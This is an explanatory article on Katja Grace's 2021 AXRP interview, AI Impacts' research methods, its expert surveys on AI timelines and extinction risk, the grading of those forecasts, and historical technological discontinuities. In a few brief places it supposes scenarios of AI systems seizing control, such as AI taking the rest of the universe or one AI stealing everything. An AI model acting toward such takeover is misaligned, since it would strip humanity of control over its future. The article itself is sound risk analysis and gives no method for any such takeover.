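# Katja Grace's 2021 AXRP interview: AI Impacts' findings, her views on AI risk, and how both have held up

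## What was the interview about, and how does AI Impacts work?

In 2021 the researcher Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a small research project that gathers evidence on when and how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and what will follow. Her background was in human ecology and philosophy. On 23 July that year, Daniel Filan published a long interview with her, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, as episode 10 of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Filan was a machine-learning researcher in academia, advised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

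The episode lasts about two hours. According to the timestamps posted with it (AXRP, 2021), about 17 minutes are on a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people. Another 33 are on how suddenly very capable AI might arrive, and 37 are on the argument that it could destroy humanity, which Grace examined for weak steps. Much of the rest is about AI Impacts itself. The only language model that Grace or her interviewer mentioned was GPT-3.

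Grace and her interviewer mostly used "human-level AI" loosely, to mean AI about as capable as a person. The survey used a stricter term, "high-level machine intelligence", for when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people, and it may be slow or fast. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI.

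An agent is a system that chooses its actions in order to reach goals. Filan said an agent works out the ways to achieve a goal and takes the best one. Grace contrasted this with a creature that only reacts, such as by stopping whenever it sees a stop light. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Grace gave an example of such a loss without extinction, in which people live on, on one planet and a bit richer than now, until the sun kills them, while AI systems take the rest of the universe and do nothing there that people value. Filan agreed with her, but said the wider world might not.

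### From a large question to a small one

Grace told Filan that AI Impacts researched questions about the long-term future of AI and organised what people already knew about them. The large questions are hard to answer directly, so the staff kept splitting them into smaller ones until they reached some they could answer.

Nobody can look up whether there will be an intelligence explosion, so AI Impacts breaks the question into smaller ones that can be researched. Grace argued that for an explosion to come out of nowhere, AI's usefulness for AI research would have to go abruptly from poor to quite good, which would already be a big jump in a technology. One can then ask whether technologies make such jumps, how often and in what circumstances, and whether a particular invention was one. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, that means finding out how good other gins were just before it, in the eighteenth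 century. Somebody at AI Impacts answers that question and publishes a web page with the conclusion at the top and the support below for readers who want it.

*Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017), an earlier profile of Grace, describes the view that AI might advance with little warning because algorithms need no factories and could improve as quickly as someone has a lucky idea. Grace replied that people have a great deal of experience with other technologies and should use it, which is why AI Impacts looks at subjects like cotton. In the 2021 interview she was more specific about when this makes sense. If someone claims that AI will move fast because it is already moving fast, she would check AI itself. If someone claims that AI will make a huge jump, it makes sense to check how often anything does, and then whether AI differs from other things in a way that makes such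 jumps more likely. There are also many more past technologies to study than past AIs.

The splitting of questions goes back to the project's beginnings. Grace and Paul Christiano, a researcher who later moved to the Alignment Research Center, started AI Impacts in 2014. According to AI Impacts, the project grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument. It says the founders turned to AI risk when they saw how little research existed on a question that affected so many decisions, including their own. Grace also saw the project as a partial answer to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky that she remembered as a call for a field of this kind. She had helped edit the paper as a junior employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

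Grace and Christiano called their arguments "structured cases" and wrote them in WorkFlowy, a program for nested bulleted lists. Each case had a claim such as "AI is risky" at the top, supporting claims beneath it, and further support beneath those. Readers who agreed with all the claims on one level were supposed to agree with the claim above, so those who rejected the top claim could trace their disagreement down the levels to the exact point of dispute.

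The format did not work well. Grace found the cases hard to build in WorkFlowy and very annoying to look at. The format also has a logical problem, because people mostly agree with claims only to a degree. Someone who gives each of five independent premises a 90% chance of being true should give only a 59% chance that all five are true, so they may agree with every line and still have considerable doubt about the conclusion. AI Impacts later called the format "fragile" and replaced it with a looser "knowledge web", in which each node is a whole page with a statement at the top and ordinary prose supporting it.

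Grace told Filan that many of AI Impacts' top-level pages, which would show why the more detailed pages mattered, did not yet exist. This matters because the reason to care about cotton gins is their connection to AI, and without the top-level pages readers have to work out that connection themselves, which few will do. Near the start of the interview, Grace had said that other people could make little use of the low-level findings unless they were putting serious time into the large questions.

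### Facts before opinions

Grace thought a project was better when it added something empirical to what the community knew, because readers then had less need to trust the researcher's judgment. If a researcher weighs all the considerations and announces a conclusion, readers cannot tell whether they would have weighed them the same way. But they can fit a new fact, such as something that happened with cotton gins, into whatever view they hold.

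When asked which work was most useful to people trying to prevent a catastrophe, Grace had named a page of arguments for expecting fast progress around human-level AI, with counter-arguments. Filan pointed out that this page is not a collection of facts. Grace answered that the distinction she had in mind was not between empirical and non-empirical work. She said a new argument, like a new fact, is concrete and "modular", so readers can take it and use it as they like.

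The answer is reasonable, but it weakens the rule, because somebody had to decide which arguments to list and how much force to give each reply. Grace agreed with Filan that the resulting page leaned against a fast takeoff. Readers who believed in a fast takeoff therefore had good reason to write a rebuttal, but Filan noticed that nobody seemed to have done so, and Grace knew of none. She guessed that a few people had changed their minds somewhat and that most had not.

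Grace preferred facts because she thought people in the field tended not to check abstract claims against the record, even claims that were easy to check, such as that AI usually goes from below human ability to above it in a short time. She also thought they wrote down their reasoning less clearly than they should. She described the texts that first laid out assumptions everyone now took for granted as "more evocative" than careful, though she allowed that evocative writing may have been what was needed at the time.

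AI Impacts chose projects less systematically than it split up questions. The staff kept a large spreadsheet of every project they had thought of. In the last serious round of choosing before the interview, each person scored each project by how much they liked it, taking into account how much it would inform other questions and how well they could carry it out. They then debated the projects that excited one person but not the others. Grace found the debate informative and wanted more of it. The staff made the final choice by intuitively weighing importance and feasibility, with some weight for obligations to funders and others. Grace used "importance" to mean how much an answer might change considered views on the larger questions.

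That standard is sensible, but Grace's own remarks show how hard it is to meet. She began by saying that better answers to the large questions should often change what people do about the risk. She was less sure near the end, when Filan asked what AI Impacts most needed to answer in the next ten years. If people learned that human-level AI was twice as likely to come soon as they had thought, she said, they would gain about "one bit" of guidance. Showing that AI posed no risk would be far more useful, because everyone working on the danger could do something else. Otherwise, she leaned towards working out in detail how things might go wrong, because people were picturing quite different events, such as one AI stealing everything at once or AI corporations destroying each other through competition. She added that she had not thought about this answer for long.

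### The comparison with academia

Grace suggested that Filan ask how AI Impacts differed from a university, and Filan, who worked in one, supplied much of the answer. Filan recalled a short AI Impacts page on how long mathematical conjectures take to solve, which consisted of little more than the question, an estimator, a dataset, a graph and the answer. Academics write longer and fancier papers, usually under someone with a doctorate in the subject, and stay near one topic. AI Impacts employed generalists, including philosophy students taking a break from their doctorates, and readily moved from one question to an unrelated one.

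Grace said this was deliberate. In her view, a rough calculation often provides most of what a discussion needs, and many such calculations haven't been done. She thought a researcher should move on after making one and return for "another level of checking" only if the answer starts to matter more. She could not quite explain why a paper took her six months when a blog post of similar quality did not.

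Grace's impression was that academics have a good method and look for questions it can handle, whereas AI Impacts started with a question and used whatever method it could find, often a bad one because no good one existed. She then wondered whether this was unfair to academics, who may be trying both to ask a good question and to answer it well. Filan still saw some truth in it, because peer reviewers check whether a paper answers its question but don't object if the answer has little value.

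When nobody reviews a page, its errors last until somebody happens to return to it. Filan said he had published a quick blog post a few days earlier that drew a lot of criticism, much of it apparently justified. Those critics in effect reviewed the post, but a page on an obscure point of industrial history may never attract any.

The more serious gap is in AI expertise. Grace said that because she had no background in machine learning, she was less equipped to do or oversee projects that lean heavily on AI, and that this was one reason AI Impacts did so much history. So its mix of topics reflected who worked there as well as what mattered most. The argument for looking at other technologies still stands, but it also depends on whether AI is different, and answering that takes people who know AI. When Filan asked what outside work would best complement her own, Grace named the same kind of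 empirical research done by people with more AI expertise, "clearly a thing that we are lacking".

AI Impacts' best-known product, its survey of machine-learning researchers, is also its most academic. Grace and co-authors, working with researchers at Yale and Oxford, published the first survey as a conventional paper, and Altmetric, a service that tracks attention to research, ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. The survey applied an established method with care, and its respondents supplied the machine-learning knowledge that AI Impacts lacked. But in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace wrote that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

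### AI Impacts since 2021

The surveys have become the main focus of the project. Grace led further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined how to turn such answers into a single forecast. Governments and journalists use the results. Grace's press page, *Media*, lists a 2023 British government discussion paper among works that drew on the 2022 round, and TIME's 2024 profile, *Katja Grace*, credits her with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers expect.

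AI Impacts also published other work on its blog from 2022 to 2024, including an essay by Grace on slowing AI down, a piece by Harlan Stewart on scientists who considered whether their research would end the world, and a series by Jeffrey Heninger on how environmentalism became partisan. In August 2024 Grace and Nathan Young published ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and put them on the project's wiki, partly filling in the upper-level pages that were missing in 2021. The blog nearly stopped after December 2024, and its only new post in 2025 was the FAQ.

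AI Impacts' staff has shrunk. In October 2023 its wiki listed four full-time members: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Stewart and Heninger. By late November 2026 all four were among the 18 past contributors on the project's About page, which listed Grace as the only researcher, with two people in support. The project was still based at MIRI. Lack of money does not obviously explain the change. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the project's grants up to July 2022 totaled more than $950,000, and Grace wrote in 2025 that funding for the survey had been easy to find.

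With one researcher, AI Impacts cannot work quite as Grace described in 2021, because scoring a spreadsheet and then arguing over the differences takes colleagues. AI Impacts also says it intends to revise its pages continuously, and it is hard to see how one person could do that for a site that so many people built. Most of the work from before 2023 is now in the wiki.

Grace has meanwhile shifted toward writing arguments. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), which appeared on both the project's blog and her own, she argues that the contest to build AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Other recent posts include "An easy coordination problem?" and "When will AI surpass us at being limited?" In November 2026, however, the most prominent item on the home page was still a report on data from the 2024 survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced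 AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

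## When did AI researchers expect human-level AI, and how good were their forecasts?

In May and June 2016, Grace and four co-authors surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied, or 21%. The invitation did not reveal the subject, because people with strong views about it might have been more likely to reply. Each person got a random subset of the questions, to keep the survey to about 12 minutes. Each of the 32 questions about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, went to between 24 and 52 people.

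Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. A smaller group estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both estimates were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Each answer consisted of three points, such as a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. Grace and colleagues turned these into a curve showing how the probability rises over time. They used the gamma distribution, which has one parameter for shape and one for scale, and chose the values that minimised the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. Then they averaged the curves:

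F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i gives to HLMI arriving within t years. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years and another gives it 10%, their combined forecast is 50%, which neither of them believes.

The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years of 2016 and a 50% chance within 45 years. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent who gave dates put a 10% chance at 15 years and a 50% chance at 40 years. The average reaches 10% sooner because a minority expected HLMI very soon.

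### Same question, different dates

The averaged forecast for full automation of labour reached a 50% probability only after 122 years. This makes little sense, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Among respondents who gave probabilities for 20 years ahead, the median was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Respondents even expected HLMI to arrive before the job of AI researcher was automated.

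The forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years away, but the second group's median probability of HLMI within 40 years was only 30%. Grace told Filan that asking for a year usually brought the forecast about a decade closer. She did not know why, but guessed that people like to give low probabilities and feel no similar urge to name distant years. The effect is less regular than she suggested. Levermore (2023), who later graded the forecasts, checked ten of the narrow tasks and found the effect in five, no difference in three and the reverse in two.

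Forecasts also varied widely by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74. Grace suspected that culture explained the gap, though Filan pointed out that many researchers study on one continent and work on another. Respondents were also unaware of how much they disagreed. More than half thought their view of HLMI's timing differed "not much" from that of the typical AI researcher.

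Grace considered the inconsistency the main finding. She warned that the usual version of the question, which asks for a date for HLMI, gets the earliest answer of the four main versions.

She still thought the answers had some value, because noisy answers can be useful on average if responses to different wordings scatter around a sensible middle. She also thought it would be surprising if human-level AI were only five years away and almost every researcher thought it was much further off. She had more faith in questions about things researchers know first-hand. One set, based on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, asked how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If someone has seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years, a constant pace implies another 20 years. In 2016 this gave dates reasonably close to the direct HLMI forecast,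 although Grace recalled that the answers of people long in the field still implied hundreds of years. The method also assumes steady progress, but 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

### The 5% answer

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace told Filan that the 5% struck her as high, since few fields think their project has a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the world or doing something similarly bad. On the survey's web page, she acknowledged that it might just reflect how poorly people handle small probabilities.

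Later evidence partly supports that doubt. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had separate questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was human inability to control AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. In the same project, people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

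So the 5% is a poor measure of the risk, but it does show that worry about extinction extends beyond a fringe of AI researchers.

### The later surveys

The later rounds, the latest in 2024, used nearly identical questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues widened the pool from two publication venues to six.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Median chance of "extremely bad" outcome |
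|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider pool of researchers does not explain the jump, because those from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. The inconsistencies remained in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents who gave dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

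Respondents still expected full automation about 70 years after HLMI. Differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The HLMI question included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which the full automation question lacked. Respondents also thought through particular jobs before answering the full automation question, but not before the HLMI one. Some may also have been guessing when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

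The full-automation dates also depend heavily on the fitting method. In 2016, the median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 3% chance of full automation within 50 years, the longest period in the question. A 50% date for such a person is far beyond the periods they were asked about, and comes almost entirely from the shape of the gamma curve. This makes the 48-year swing between two surveys weaker evidence of a change in opinion.

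Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data examined choices like this. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, announced the reanalysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) and recommended it to anyone interested in the trade-offs in collecting, analysing and presenting experts' estimates. The reanalysis came with open-source code, so critics who dislike one way of combining the answers can try another.

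Critics have also asked whether people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace replied in the October 2025 AI Impacts FAQ that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Most tellingly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about those impacts also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar.

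That last result makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the 5%. It is weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. Grace acknowledged some bias in both directions. Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia also replied less often but saw more risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* concludes that seniority made little difference to opinions about extremely bad outcomes. That is mostly true, but only 48% of people with 20 or more years in their field gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so the median for these veterans was below 5%.

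### Grading the forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but many of the 32 narrow tasks from 2016 have come due. In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which of them AI had achieved and gave the median forecasts a Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a forecast of 80%:

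- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore estimated that they had expected about 9 of the milestones by then, and judged that 10 had happened. Their score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26 or 0.27; Levermore gives both) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well.

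I would rate the forecasts lower. Ten of the 32 milestones, or 31%, had happened, and a forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right number, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. But they were only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks would come first. Of the eight milestones they gave at least a 50% chance of happening by then, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24.

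Levermore's method was somewhat hard on the forecasters. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, Levermore counted it as 10% at the time of grading, although a smooth curve would have given more. Levermore also counted only public achievements, while the survey had asked what a leading lab could do within a year if it tried. Many verdicts required judgement, and Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. Forecasters who do well a few years ahead may also still do poorly over decades.

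The table below updates a selection to December 2026. Each forecast is the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%, and comes from the 2016 survey unless marked. The February 2023 verdicts are Levermore's.

| Milestone | Forecast | Status | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | Late |
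| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Met by February 2023 | On time |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | Met by February 2023 | Slightly early |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met by February 2023 | Slightly early |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | Met after February 2023 | Early or on time; doubtful |
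| Automate truck driving | 2027 | Driverless on some routes | Not yet due |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Unsettled | Not yet due; doubtful |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 | About 25 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 survey) | Met in 2026 | About 24 years early |
| Automate surgery | 2053 | Not met | Not yet due |
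| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Proofs met in 2026 | About 33 years early; partly doubtful |

Several of these verdicts depend on wording. Chatbots can write a school essay that would earn a high grade, but under the survey's definition the essay must also pass plagiarism detectors, and it is unclear whether software that looks for AI writing counts. The bestseller only has to be good enough to make the list, which is hard to judge because sales also depend on fame and marketing. The company Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, but automating truck driving as an occupation means doing the whole job better and more cheaply than human drivers.

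Levermore noted in 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and coding and behind them in games and robotics. Since then, the forecasts have been furthest off, by a wide margin, in mathematics. Respondents in 2016 who gave probabilities put a median of 5% on AI matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years, and a median of 5% on it proving publishable theorems in that time. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. A 5% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.90.

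In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, which OpenAI denies taking from Buckmaster's unpublished work. A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. The 2016 milestone also required AI to think up the theorems, which this model may not have done. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that it had been given about 4,000 problems to work on.

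The 2023 forecasts are more embarrassing than those of 2016, because the forecasters had already seen ChatGPT. They expected AI to take 22 years to produce publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and AI solved one in three years. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it did either. This counts against Grace's argument that researchers would probably notice if human-level AI were close, since most of them did not notice how close AI was in mathematics.

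HLMI will not necessarily arrive decades early as well, because it requires machines to be better than people at every task. Its date therefore depends on the last task machines master, and the survey's late milestones include physical work. Still, other forecasters have moved their dates earlier, as the researchers did. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, though that question does not require machines to beat people at every task.

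## Does technology advance in sudden jumps, and will AI?

If AI became far more capable overnight, people would have no warning, and its makers might gain a decisive lead. If it improved gradually, people could prepare, and could use the weaker systems to help deal with the stronger ones. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts therefore looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. It called these jumps discontinuities and measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

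### Measuring a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers took the progress since the last data point, divided it by the average yearly progress up to then, and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

Jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a machine's output has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 100. A year later, a new machine reaches 320 instead of the 102 expected from the trend. The gain of 220 units equals 110 years of progress at the old rate but took one year, so the jump is 109 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress does not count as a jump.

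For an exponential trend, the size of the jump depends on how long the old growth rate would have taken to produce the same gain. If output had been growing by 2% a year, getting from 100 to 320 would have taken about 59 years, so the jump would be 58 years. AI Impacts called jumps of at least 100 years "large" and those of 10 to 100 years "moderate", so the same machine is a moderate discontinuity if the past trend was exponential and a large one on the other reading.

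Researchers chose between these readings by judgement. They treated trends that did not curve upwards as linear, leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases, and rarely looked for a better-fitting curve. The choice of curve can decide the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens towards a vertical line. Researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged it to be a clear break from a clear trend.

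*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) gives a real example of a sudden jump. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over a century at the old rate.

### Ten events in 38 trends

The bridge is one of ten events that caused large, robust jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The table lists seven others, and four cases where a reader might expect a large jump but AI Impacts did not find one.

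| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
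| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
| Penicillin | Deaths from syphilis in the US | None over 10 years |
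| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | None over 10 years |

An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it was a sudden jump in progress. Grace told Filan that American cotton production was already rising rapidly just before Whitney's cotton gin appeared. Penicillin replaced a syphilis drug that was such an improvement that people called it the "magic bullet". Earlier, doctors had treated syphilis with mercury, or by giving patients malaria so that the fever would fight the infection. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was easier for patients to tolerate, but AI Impacts found no good data on that.

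In the interview, Grace summed up the result as roughly 10 very big jumps in 38 trends. She was counting events, and one event can cause jumps in several trends. The ten events caused 14 jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), an update on the study, puts the number of trends at 37.

Neither figure is a base rate for technologies in general. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. It then favoured cases that looked likely to contain jumps and had usable data. It describes the 32% as a loose upper bound, but warns that it studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps in them.

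*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 50 technologies in a sample meant to be closer to random and puts the share with a big jump at 8% to 24%. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that the true rate was probably well below what either list suggested. Some of the post's categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, so one jump in a category reveals little about a typical technology within it.

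For AI, the chance of a jump at a particular time matters more than the chance of one at some point in a technology's history. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, and 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. Grace told Filan that even if a technology is likely to jump at some stage, it is much less likely to jump at a given level of progress, such as human ability.

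The study still made Grace think jumps were more common than she had believed, but AI Impacts did not revise all its pages to reflect this. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), its list of arguments about artificial general intelligence, calls the base rate "extremely low" and mentions only about five verified examples, though AI Impacts last updated the page in May 2020, a month after Grace had announced ten events.

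### What a smooth trend can hide

Critics of the study have argued that anyone can make a jump disappear by choosing the right measure or finding an obscure forerunner. For example, poor motor cars existed for years before good ones, so a graph of car performance may look smooth. But an investor in the horse trade could ignore cars until they suddenly mattered. On this view, most of the people a change affected were not tracking the technology's progress, and the useful question is whether the change was sudden for them.

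Others reply that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, improve faster and then overtake them without any jump. Cars, for example, took a long time to displace horses. This is a good answer to someone who expects a sudden advance without warning, but people who notice a technology only when it overtakes the old one may still be surprised.

The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The 1919 flight crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI might likewise improve for years with little effect on a job it can't quite do unaided, and then take over the job quickly.

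AlexNet is a harder case for AI Impacts' method. Every team in the ImageNet competition, which tests programs on labelling photographs, got at least 25% of images wrong in both 2010 and 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* records that AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong in 2012. AI Impacts does not count this as a ten-year discontinuity, partly because the earlier trend was quite steep and only two years long. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the most important thing about AlexNet, which is that it persuaded much of the field to switch to deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

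In reply to the general worry, AI Impacts argues that jumps should be rarer in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. It reasons that if guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. The value of a gun for its price would then not jump, even if bullet speed did. AI Impacts' data fit this argument. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.3 for the six that roughly tracked what the product was for.

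Six trends is a small sample, and the argument assumes that people can foresee the reward and spend accordingly. Nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in value for money, because they were not clearly a cheaper way to make explosions, but they were still a sudden change for everyone who had to plan for war.

### How wide is the human range?

Even without a jump, AI could quickly go from the level of a weak human to beyond the best one. Many people have expected this because humans seem so alike compared with all the other minds that could exist. AI Impacts checked by measuring how long AI took to go from beginner level to matching or passing the best people at various tasks. Filan cited 3 years for ImageNet, 21 for the video game StarCraft, 30 each for chess and Go, and 38 for English draughts.

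The figure for chess is too low. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from 1957, when a program played like a beginner, to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human's. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, another LessWrong post, describes how Grace's data on chess and Go changed the mind of a prominent writer who had found the argument for a quick crossing "really convincing".

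Grace compared people to wheelbarrows to explain to Filan how the range of human performance could be so wide. Wheelbarrows may all have the same design, but each is broken in its own way, so some work well and others hardly work at all. If humans also share a design and differ in their faults, such as harmful mutations, their performance could range from nearly perfect down to zero. The example shows that a shared design doesn't guarantee similar performance, but Grace said she didn't know whether the explanation was right for humans.

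Filan remained puzzled, pointing out that no fish is better at mathematics than his friend but worse than he is. Grace answered that other animals score zero at many such tasks, so humans may cover most of the scale above zero. Filan also wondered whether the human range would shrink if everyone tried as hard as the champions. Grace thought there was already enough evidence against that for many activities, because many enthusiasts never come near the top.

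She also suggested that ImageNet might be different because people evolved to recognise things by sight, so nearly everyone does it well, whereas nobody is good at chess without practice. If that is right, AI should cross the human range fastest in skills that almost everyone has because of evolution.

The dates behind these times are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) took its beginner level from five people who tried the task with no time limit, and its expert level from one trained annotator. If the best of the five had set the beginner level, AlexNet would not have reached it in 2012. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, took the starting date from private conversations with programmers and the end date from a win over a strong professional who was not the world's best. For Go,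 Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could say only that programs had passed beginners by 1987. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends the range in 1994, when a program drew six games against the world champion before he withdrew with cancer.

Most of the cases are games. One exception is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says that software took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

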